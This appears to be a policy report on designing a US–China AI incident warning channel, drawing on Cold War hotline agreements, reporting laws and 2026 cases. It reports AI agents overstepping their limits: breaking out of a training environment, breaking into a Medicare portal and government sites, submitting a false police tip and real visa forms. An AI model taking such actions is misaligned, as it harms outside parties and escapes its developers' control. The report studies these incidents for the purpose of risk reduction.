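| Review | A yearly meeting on incidents (1972) | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no published schedule after November 2026 | In part |
| Means of checking | Each side's satellites, radars and other sensors | Not stated | No |

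A blank in the table may mean that the governments have no agreement on that point, or that they have kept one private. Secrecy about message formats does little harm, since duty officers could have used the coded warnings of 1976 without the public knowing about them. Secrecy about what triggers a warning is more of a problem for AI, because the companies that build frontier models would often be the first to know of a failure.

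The missing details also don't prove delay, since by early December 2026 American and Chinese officials had had only a little over two months since the summit. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline, even though they were choosing equipment for a single purpose. The US–Soviet working groups of 1971 started with a much clearer idea of what an accident was than American and Chinese officials had of an AI incident.

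The missing duty to reply deserves the most attention because of China's record with the defence telephone link. A short warning can help even if nobody answers it. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese system had malfunctioned and nobody had ordered an attack, American officials could use that information straight away. But if Washington detected an attack by an unknown AI system and asked whether it was Chinese, silence could look like an admission. The 1976 protocol required an urgent answer to such a question about a nuclear incident, but the 2015 US–China annex lets the receiving side refuse a call.

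Even a prompt message would have an uncertain effect. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The Soviet recipient of an ATOM 222 message had a printed text explaining what the Americans wanted, but an American official who received a message about a Chinese "AI incident" would have no agreed text to consult, unless the governments have written one in private.

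### A warning channel inside the trade talks

Bessent leads on AI because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue, and because he has long been interested in the subject. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that his small staff will struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want to join the talks.

The arrangement has advantages. Bessent is close to the president, and his counterpart, He Lifeng, is a vice premier. The two trade teams had held eight rounds of talks by September 2026 and also speak by video, so they have more practice dealing with each other than the two militaries do. Beijing has a reason to keep the meetings going because it wants lower tariffs and easier access to American technology. The military talks it cancelled in 2022 to punish Washington over Taiwan mattered more to the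 Americans than to China.

A trade dispute could stop work on the channel. The governments' tariff truce was due to end on 10 November, and the leaders extended it by only two months, according to ABC News. The truce's future now seems to depend on the Miami meeting. Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, though Beijing had consistently asked to reopen them. In early November, He Lifeng protested to Bessent and Greer about recent American trade restrictions, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

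Trump and Xi still met three days later, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. This suggests that the trade talks can survive a fair amount of anger, though it is less certain that they could survive the end of the truce. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test relations further. If Beijing walked out of the trade talks, the officials who are supposed to design the AI channel would stop meeting.

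Trade negotiators work by exchanging concessions, so they may also be tempted to bargain over the channel. If one government thinks the other wants warnings more, it can ask for something in return. The AI channel could start in the trade talks and then have its own signed text, as the launch notices did in 1988, so that a tariff dispute would not automatically suspend it.

A malfunction in a military AI system could fall under the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, the AI incident channel or both, and the governments have not said which line officials should use. If the Treasury and the Pentagon each assume the other has sent a warning, Beijing will not receive one.

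### Who could answer the messages

Treasury officials can negotiate a channel, but they may not be the right people to staff it around the clock. Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap," in which the agencies that know how to test frontier models have little power and the powerful agencies know less about testing.

The most experienced US government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary arrangements, and cannot order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

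Several other American agencies have part of what the channel would need:

- The National Security Agency has deep knowledge of cyberattacks and great influence in government, but as an intelligence service it would be an awkward partner for Chinese officials.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates policy on network defence, which covers only some kinds of AI incident.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.
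- The State Department has an arms control bureau responsible for escalation risks. It also houses the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose staff already translate and pass on foreign notices day and night.

The State Department centre looks like the most practical place to receive messages, though Asia Society does not propose it. The centre's officers could forward a warning to CAISI and the Pentagon without evaluating a model themselves.

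Responsibility is less clear on the Chinese side. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, the industry ministry oversees technology companies, and the police and state security ministries deal with cybercrime and espionage. The foreign ministry handled the Geneva talks, the commerce ministry speaks for the current ones, and the army would control any military system that failed. A newer network of technical institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, works with foreign researchers. Asia Society finds that Beijing has not given any of them clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

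A message sent to the commerce ministry might therefore have to pass through several bureaucracies before it reached an officer monitoring the effects of an AI failure. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch had to pass only from the Russian foreign ministry to the defence ministry, and it did not get through. Each government could reduce this risk, without first reorganising its agencies, by promising to deliver warnings to named technical and military offices.

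American secrecy could make it harder to agree on a threshold. Under an executive order of June 2026, intelligence and security agencies are developing a classified test to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough for government review. Washington could not use this test to define a reportable incident without showing at least part of it to Beijing.

Asia Society expects that building technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures will take at least one to two years. That is reasonable for a dialogue on how to test models, because each side needs experts who can follow the other's methods. A basic warning line could start sooner. To report that a system has failed and that nobody ordered an attack, an officer needs the authority to send the message and enough information to know it is true, but not a full evaluation of the model.

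## Which AI incidents should trigger a warning

An officer can't send a warning until the two governments have agreed which events call for one. Since 2021, analysts have proposed several definitions of which AI incidents should count, most of which borrow from the Cold War agreements or their later US–China copies. Some would cover events that a rival could mistake for an attack, as the 1971 agreement did. Others would cover accidents so large that both countries would have to respond, even if neither suspected the other.

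### The main designs

The 2021 CNAS report proposed an agreement on autonomous military systems modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ruhl notes that the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US president and Congress, made the same suggestion. The design suits uncrewed ships and aircraft because they meet the other side's forces in the open, much as destroyers did in the 1960s. It is of little use when a chatbot misreads intelligence or a hacking program escapes control.

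*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) records a workshop that OpenAI held with a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The first two of its six measures are crisis hotlines, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and sharing information about incidents. Shoker and colleagues point out that companies develop most foundation models, so governments could not carry out many of the measures alone. The US and Soviet governments, by contrast, owned the missiles and warships that their agreements covered.

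Ruhl's own proposal, from 2024, follows the 1971 agreement most closely. Under an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement," the US and China would warn each other of incidents over a hotline and could also announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance. Ruhl gives two examples of incidents that should count. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese to know that the system's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained a model that is building up resources on the stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to vital infrastructure. In November 2026, Bessent described the channel as a duty to report only on one's own models, which would not cover the second example.

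After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson and Koh offered a fuller definition of an AI incident as a "discrete event" in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include thieves spreading a stolen frontier model and a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate, and hostile acts clearly committed by a state. Use of the channel would be voluntary, and officials would exchange technical facts over it without arguing about who was responsible. The closest Cold War model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Karson and Koh suggest copying the centers' staffing and also want a similar routine exchange of messages.

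Their test, whether an incident requires an urgent, large-scale response, is closer to the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents than to the 1971 agreement. It depends on whether other countries need help limiting the damage, not on whether they might misread what happened. China's summary of the September summit is partly consistent with this approach. Lonergan reports that the summary mentioned jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI," which goes beyond accidents.

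The most elaborate design comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. (Elmgren is the Karson of Karson and Koh, and both proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.) They want a standing dialogue with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
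- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Godek and Elmgren's model is the US–China maritime agreement of 1998, which copied its yearly review from the US–Soviet naval agreement. They cite it as evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The record only partly supports this. The maritime talks were of no use in the Hainan crisis of 2001, and China cancelled them in 2022, but the two sides were meeting again in November 2026. A forum with such gaps could still produce good definitions, which are not urgent, but it would be poorly suited to emergency warnings.

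The designs also differ over who should run the channel, and this affects which incidents it would catch. A civilian office, for example, might not hear of an error inside a military command until it was too late to send a useful message. Karson and Koh nevertheless prefer civilian agencies, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Jiang wants a military hotline, according to Reuters. Godek and Elmgren would include both civilian and military cybersecurity officials and adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

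### The old clauses in AI terms

The table gives one possible AI version of each main Cold War clause.

| Old clause | Draft AI trigger | What a notice would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained detonation (1971) | An AI system has acted without orders, or for unknown reasons, inside the other country's military networks or vital infrastructure | What the system did, whether anyone ordered it, whether it is still running |
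| Unidentified object on a warning system (1971) | A party detects what looks like an AI-driven attack, cannot tell who is behind it and suspects the other side | Start time, kind of network, technical traces the other side can look for, a request for an answer |
| Planned launch (1971 and 1988) | A party is about to begin a very large training run or deploy a new AI-enabled military system | Date, organisation responsible, general type of system |
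| Dangerous activity at sea (1972) | An exercise with autonomous ships or aircraft near the other side's forces, or a near collision involving one | Area and hours, number of machines, how to contact the people in charge |
| Yearly review (1972) | A fixed date, and any serious notice since the last meeting | Notices sent, notices that one side thinks it should have received, proposed changes to the rules |

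Instruments in many countries detect a large nuclear explosion within minutes, and nobody disputes that something has happened. When an AI system enters a computer network, it may leave traces much like those of a human hacker, and nobody may look at them for weeks. The words "without orders" are also hard to apply to AI. If a company tells an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself) to find some figures, and the agent breaks into a server to get them, it is following an instruction in a way the company did not intend. The 1971 agreement also required the owner of a weapon to try to render it harmless. A company can similarly shut down a model on its own computers, but it cannot shut down a stolen copy running elsewhere.

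The clause on unidentified objects is hard to apply to AI incidents because their origin can be difficult to determine. A missile's path points back toward its launch site, but a network attacker can work through computers in a third country. The model may also come from a different country than its users. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which state-sponsored hackers linked to China used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to spy on vital infrastructure in several countries. If each government had to report on its own country's models, Washington would have had to notify Beijing of an operation by Chinese-linked hackers.

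Karson and Koh avoid this absurd result by excluding attacks clearly carried out by a state. But officials can apply the exclusion only after they know who was responsible, and in the most dangerous cases they won't know. A ban on discussing attribution could also rule out the most useful question, whether the attack came from the other side. The coded hotline messages of 1976 let a government ask this about a missile or a nuclear incident without accusing anyone. An AI channel would need an equivalent message, even if it excluded longer arguments about blame.

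The clause on planned missile launches would be easy to adapt to AI training runs but would do little good. A training run takes place inside a data centre and looks nothing like an attack, so no announcement is needed to keep a rival from mistaking it for one. Announcing it would tell the rival how fast a company was progressing, and the rival could not use satellites to check what the computers were doing. When Ruhl proposed announcing training runs, a 2023 American executive order required companies to report such runs to their own government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

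Tests of hacking ability would be a better subject for advance notice, because they can spill into other people's networks. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI models escaped from a training environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. A day's notice of a risky test might help foreign network defenders recognise stray traffic. But companies expect their tests to stay contained, and they run far too many for governments to announce each one. The launch notices work because missile tests are rare and deliberately visible.

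The naval clause transfers best, at least to machines at sea and in the air. Both sides can see an uncrewed ship, warnings to mariners already exist, and the ship could show an agreed light or flag when no human is steering. Commanders would probably resist explaining how the ship reacts to other vessels, because a rival who knew that it always turned away could push it off course. The clause does not transfer to military networks, which have no equivalent of the high seas. A foreign program inside such a network is almost always there secretly, like the submarines that the 1972 rules did not try to regulate.

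The review clause would lose one of its main strengths if applied to AI, because there would no longer be two crews to describe the same event. The records of an AI failure usually belong to a company, so Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the subgroups of the dialogue they propose. Yearly meetings are also too far apart, since a company may replace the model within months. It would be better to hold a review a few weeks after each serious notice and to meet at least once a year. The navies added a rule on mock attacks against non-military ships after their first review, and the triggers for AI warnings will probably need correcting even sooner.

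Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more optimistic about the speed of change and the role of companies. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as the models do. It also notes that companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a secret weapons programme. Both points help with definitions, but they are of little use to a duty officer who needs to know what a particular company's model has just done.

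### A false report about a Chinese ship

The false AI report about a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026 seems to have brought American and Chinese forces closer to a clash than any other publicly known AI error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) gives more of the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

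The analyst behind it worked at US Special Operations Command and had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot falsely answered that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components, and the analyst used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report. The format apparently made it look like any other report, and it circulated within the military. Officials checked the underlying intelligence only after aircraft had taken off, and then called off the boarding.

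The account relies on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war," but a boarding might have led only to a furious protest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

None of the draft triggers required a notice while the danger was growing. No AI system had entered a Chinese network, and the Americans thought they had found a smuggler, not an AI-driven attack. As far as the public account shows, they did not know that AI was the problem until they were about to call off the operation. A rule limited to AI incidents can't help when the people involved don't yet know that AI is the problem.

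A broader rule could have required Washington to ask Beijing about any ship before boarding it on such grounds. Beijing would have denied the accusation, and the Americans could not have known whether the denial was honest. If the ship had been carrying the cargo, asking would also have given the crew time to hide it or change course. Commanders would therefore have good reason to reject the rule for all interceptions, including the few based on a false report.

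A notice makes more sense once officials had found the mistake. The United States would have had the duty to send it, since its forces had made the error. A very short message could have said that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of faulty intelligence and had cancelled the operation. If the Chinese had seen the aircraft, the message would have explained why they were there. If the boarding had gone ahead and someone had died, a prompt admission might have mattered a great deal, because Chinese leaders would have been deciding whether the United States had meant to attack a Chinese ship.

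To cover this case, an agreement could require a warning whenever an AI system's error has led one party to use force against the other, or to visibly prepare to. This trigger is narrower than a duty to report every mistake in military AI, and it concerns actions that the other side could see and misread. It also does not depend on whether the AI was out of control, which it was not in this case. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), Biddle stresses that the chatbot misled the military under direct human supervision, while public debate was about rogue AI.

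Karson and Koh's definition would probably not cover the case. The error endangered lives, but fixing it required an officer to cancel an order, not a large-scale response. The people running their civilian channel might also have known nothing about it.

Sending the notice would have required Washington to admit an embarrassing failure, and perhaps to reveal that it had intercepted communications about the ship. There is no public sign that it told Beijing anything before CNN's report appeared months later. As with the false missile alarm of 1979, the other government may have learned of the mistake from American journalists.

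### An OpenAI model in an Australian government service

The Australian case was much less dangerous but is much better documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

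| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
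| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI and the later documents date it to June.

Australia is not a party to the US–China channel, so the channel could not have required a notice. Even if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington would not have had to notify Beijing under a trigger that required a risk of war. The agent reached program files and settings behind a website of aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had deleted anything. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive."

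A trigger based on a list of protected sectors would have produced a different answer. Jiang wants special protection for energy, finance and healthcare infrastructure, and a health insurance portal could count as healthcare. The trigger would then treat a break-in at a statistics website much like one at a hospital. The draft in the table has the same weakness unless the governments define "vital infrastructure" by what would happen if it failed.

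Timing is a more serious difficulty. If the deadline had run from the break-in, nobody could have met any reasonable limit, because OpenAI found the incident only during a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs. If it had run from when the company recorded the event, the US government could have sent a notice in mid-August at the earliest, and only if OpenAI had told it at once. Domestic law determines how quickly companies must report to their government. An agreement between governments can sensibly set a deadline only from when an official learns of the event, so a notice could meet the deadline and still arrive two months after the break-in.

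This delay would also undermine the duty to answer questions. If Chinese investigators had found the intrusion in early July, traced it to an American company and asked the US government whether it was responsible, American officials might have checked with their own agencies and honestly said no. In September they would have had to admit that an American model had done it, and Chinese officials would have had reason to doubt their next denial. A fixed reply such as "not ordered by this government, still checking with companies" would be less reassuring but safer.

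Earlier notice would have helped Australia, mainly by letting the agency fix the vulnerability sooner. It would not have calmed any suspicion in June, because Australian agencies had not detected the break-in. The warning was useful more for revealing a weakness in Australia's own defences than for preventing Australia from misreading a rival.

OpenAI's email had much of what a good notice needs. It described how the model had made the server carry out instructions, listed what the review had not found, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency took nearly 36 hours to notice it. Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government was not confident until the briefing on 22 September that it knew what the agent had been doing. These delays occurred even though the United States and Australia are close allies and nobody was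 trying to keep the message from the people who needed it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response and called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident." Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the company admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly. ABC News reports in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian agency a few days later.

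### Thresholds that are too high or too low

Both cases would fall below the thresholds in some existing rules. Gomez and colleagues point to California's law on frontier models, which uses figures such as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The European Union's AI Act also generally requires harm to have occurred. Such thresholds may suit a regulator deciding which accidents to investigate, but they don't suit a warning between nuclear powers, which is meant to arrive before anyone gets hurt. The 1979 false alarm at NORAD, for example, would not have met them because it caused no deaths or damage.

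A very low threshold would bury the important warnings. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" for events that did or could have harmed people, property or the environment. That scope is sensible for research, but it would trigger far too many emergency warnings. The public AI Incident Database already has thousands of entries. Even if the only incidents that counted were models breaking into other people's systems, there would have been a steady run of notices in the summer of 2026. Besides the OpenAI cases, the German Marshall Fund lists three organisations that Anthropic's models compromised in July, and similar episodes with Google's Gemini and with Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Most of the known cases involve American models, so Washington would have sent most of the notices.

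Slow harms pose a different problem because there is no single moment at which to report them. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues observe that a rule triggered by the presence of such harm would require constant warnings, while a rule triggered by single events would never apply. They suggest reporting unusual changes in the rate instead. Even those reports belong in a regular meeting rather than on an emergency line.

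Gomez and colleagues also tested their own threshold. They applied eight criteria to ten incidents and sorted each incident into one of three groups: escalate, alert or discard. They followed existing rules that exclude military AI, and so discarded a case of Israeli military targeting. They would probably have discarded the Chinese ship too. They might have escalated the Australian break-in, because they escalate any loss of control by a developer, even when nobody has been harmed. This order is reasonable for regulators of commercial AI, but it should be reversed if the aim is to prevent a war.

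Two ideas from Gomez and colleagues would still be useful between Washington and Beijing. One is to treat related incidents as a group, as EU rules require banks to do with computer failures that share a cause. OpenAI's two Australian disclosures could then have gone into a single notice, and a series of small break-ins could cross a threshold that none of them reached alone. The other is a short list of incidents that must always be reported, just as World Health Organization members must report even a single case of smallpox. The proposed AI list covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer.

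A list meant to prevent war, by contrast, might include only an AI system acting without orders inside the other side's nuclear command or warning networks, and the use or visible preparation of force because of an AI error. Both entries describe effects, so they would stay current when a new kind of model appeared, unlike the 1988 definition of a missile, which the Oreshnik made outdated. Governments that also wanted help containing shared dangers could add the theft of a frontier model, but that warning would be less urgent.

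Everything else could go into a slower exchange, perhaps monthly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly separates continuing exchanges for learning from formal notices of particular events. Karson and Koh suggest that the two countries build a standard form on existing work such as the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. That framework is meant to help policymakers understand incidents and compare them across countries, which suits the slower exchange. An emergency message should fit in a few lines, like the ATOM codes.

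Even with a short list, the sender would still have to judge some things, especially whether a system acted without orders. But this would be easier than the judgement the 1971 agreement requires, because an officer can establish that an American model is inside a Chinese warning network without predicting whether Beijing would go to war over it.

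## Getting incident reports from AI companies to governments

A government can't warn others about an event it doesn't know about. Under the Cold War agreements, each government owned the missiles, submarines and radars it reported on, so learning of an accident mostly meant getting the facts up a chain of command. Officers sometimes hid things, as the Soviet radar commander who caused a false alarm in January 1978 did when he didn't tell his superiors what he was doing. But Moscow could order such officers to explain themselves.

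With most frontier models, a company holds the records of a failure and first decides whether anything worth reporting has happened. The US government can't warn China about a failure that OpenAI or Anthropic hasn't noticed or mentioned. Military users are the main exception. The analyst whose chatbot misread a Chinese ship's cargo worked for the US armed forces, so the government already had the facts.

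### What companies must report

Three of the rules in the table below are binding now. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the two federal entries are not laws.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
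| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
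| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | A network incident that officials would rank as "relatively major" or worse | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators | The supervising agency and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and related rules |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None; it concerns tests before release | Up to 30 days' access before release | Security agencies and CAISI, the federal model-testing centre | None |
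| White House demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models," undefined | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still in design | None stated |

California requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them, including a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. A model that breaks into a website without harming anyone would usually not qualify. The reporting deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident, so it doesn't apply to incidents a company fails to discover.

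New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of her state's law in March 2026. It borrows many of California's definitions, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the 72-hour deadline as a marked difference. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept fixed deadlines in place of "undue delay." They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

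The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to the operator of the damaged network, while the American and European rules apply to the model's developer. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, the company would have an hour to tell its regulator and the police. The Chinese government could learn of the break-in weeks before the American government did. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company, the Chinese measures would not clearly require the model's developer to report anything, because no network in China was damaged.

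A Chinese developer may also have little to report. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that almost all Chinese models are open source, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. When a downloaded copy misbehaves on someone else's computers, the developer has no records of it.

### The White House demand of October 2026

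The June 2026 order encourages companies to let the government test their most capable models before release, as Asia Society explains. The tests may show officials what a model can do, but a company that takes part has not promised to tell them when something goes wrong.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with leading AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it.

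The administration's tone changed ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, the president's new AI task force, declared that prompt notification by AI companies was "not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. The task force warned companies against "delayed notification" but set no deadline or penalty and didn't define an incident. It cited a memorandum of understanding with the companies as the legal basis, so it's unclear which law a company would break by staying silent.

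The task force then assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The task force began work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it may not finish before early 2027.

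By mid-November, incentives had apparently replaced the threats. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page, reports that the task force advised agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they disclosed serious security incidents. There is a good case for this, because a company that expects a report to be used against it will have lawyers review every sentence, and early warnings are bound to contain mistakes. But if the protection also covers reports that arrive months late, it removes one of the few reasons to hurry. A better rule would protect only companies that report within a day or two of discovering an incident.

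None of this had produced a working duty to report by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report. On 3 December the Justice Department told firms that it expected them to detect and fix AI problems quickly but would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026).

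### Which reports could go abroad

Of these rules, only the EU's explicitly provides for sharing information with a foreign authority. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU would need such an agreement with China before it could use the article to warn Chinese regulators.

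The European rule could still affect the US–China channel. An American company that sells a model in Europe is legally required to report a serious incident to the AI Office and faces heavy fines if it doesn't, while its duty to tell Washington is based on a press statement. The Commission could therefore receive a formal report on an American model before the US government does.

In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may forward an incident report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but foreign governments are not on the list. The text published by Counsel Stack requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before forwarding a report, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. A warning to another country based on a Californian report would have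 to go through the federal government, and California is not obliged to send the report there.

Once a report reached Washington, officials would be cautious about sharing it, because the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. If the report described cyber capabilities, classification could prevent them from sharing it at all. The Chinese measures send reports up through the cyberspace offices and the police, and do not provide for sharing them with another government.

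California can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own, and New York has a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A company could then send a single report directly to Washington. But California requires the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent to its own, and the October demand has no definition or fixed deadline to compare with California's.

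Most of the confidentiality problem would go away if the government sent a rival government only the few facts it urgently needs, rather than a copy of the company's report. Those facts seldom include a trade secret. Companies could agree in advance that the government may forward them while the technical account stays confidential. California's required form would need extra questions, since it asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not whether it affected another country.

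### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

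The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, roughly ten weeks after this one occurred and a week or two before it told the police.

Anthropic disclosed other cases at the same time. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, about five months after the first.

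SB 53 probably would not have required a report on any of this, since nobody was hurt and a catastrophe was not likely. A sensible agreement between the US and China would not have required a notice either. But the model was working on pages chosen at random. One of them could have been on a Chinese police site, and investigators there might have suspected deliberate interference.

### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

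The second case went much faster once the companies understood what they had found. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

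The US government acted on the information and shared it with at least one ally before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer encryption faster. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, then confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). No public report describes a similar briefing for the Chinese government.

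It is doubtful that this was an AI incident, since the models found something important and nobody has described a malfunction or any harm. The companies also had reasons of their own to tell the government quickly. They needed other people to replace vulnerable systems, and they would have faced severe criticism if an attack had come first. The Philadelphia tip gave them no such incentive and could only embarrass them.

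The case also shows that a report can reach the government promptly and still not be passed on. A weakness in widely used encryption is valuable to an intelligence service. The National Security Agency both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep details from a rival even though its defensive staff would like the weakness fixed everywhere. The companies published a warning without the method, which was a reasonable compromise. Chinese network operators learned that they should hurry, but not which systems to replace first.

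### Where the time goes

The following table traces a warning from the original event to the right office in another country. The longest delays come before any government is involved.

| Stage | Time taken in known cases | Current legal limit |
|---|---|---|
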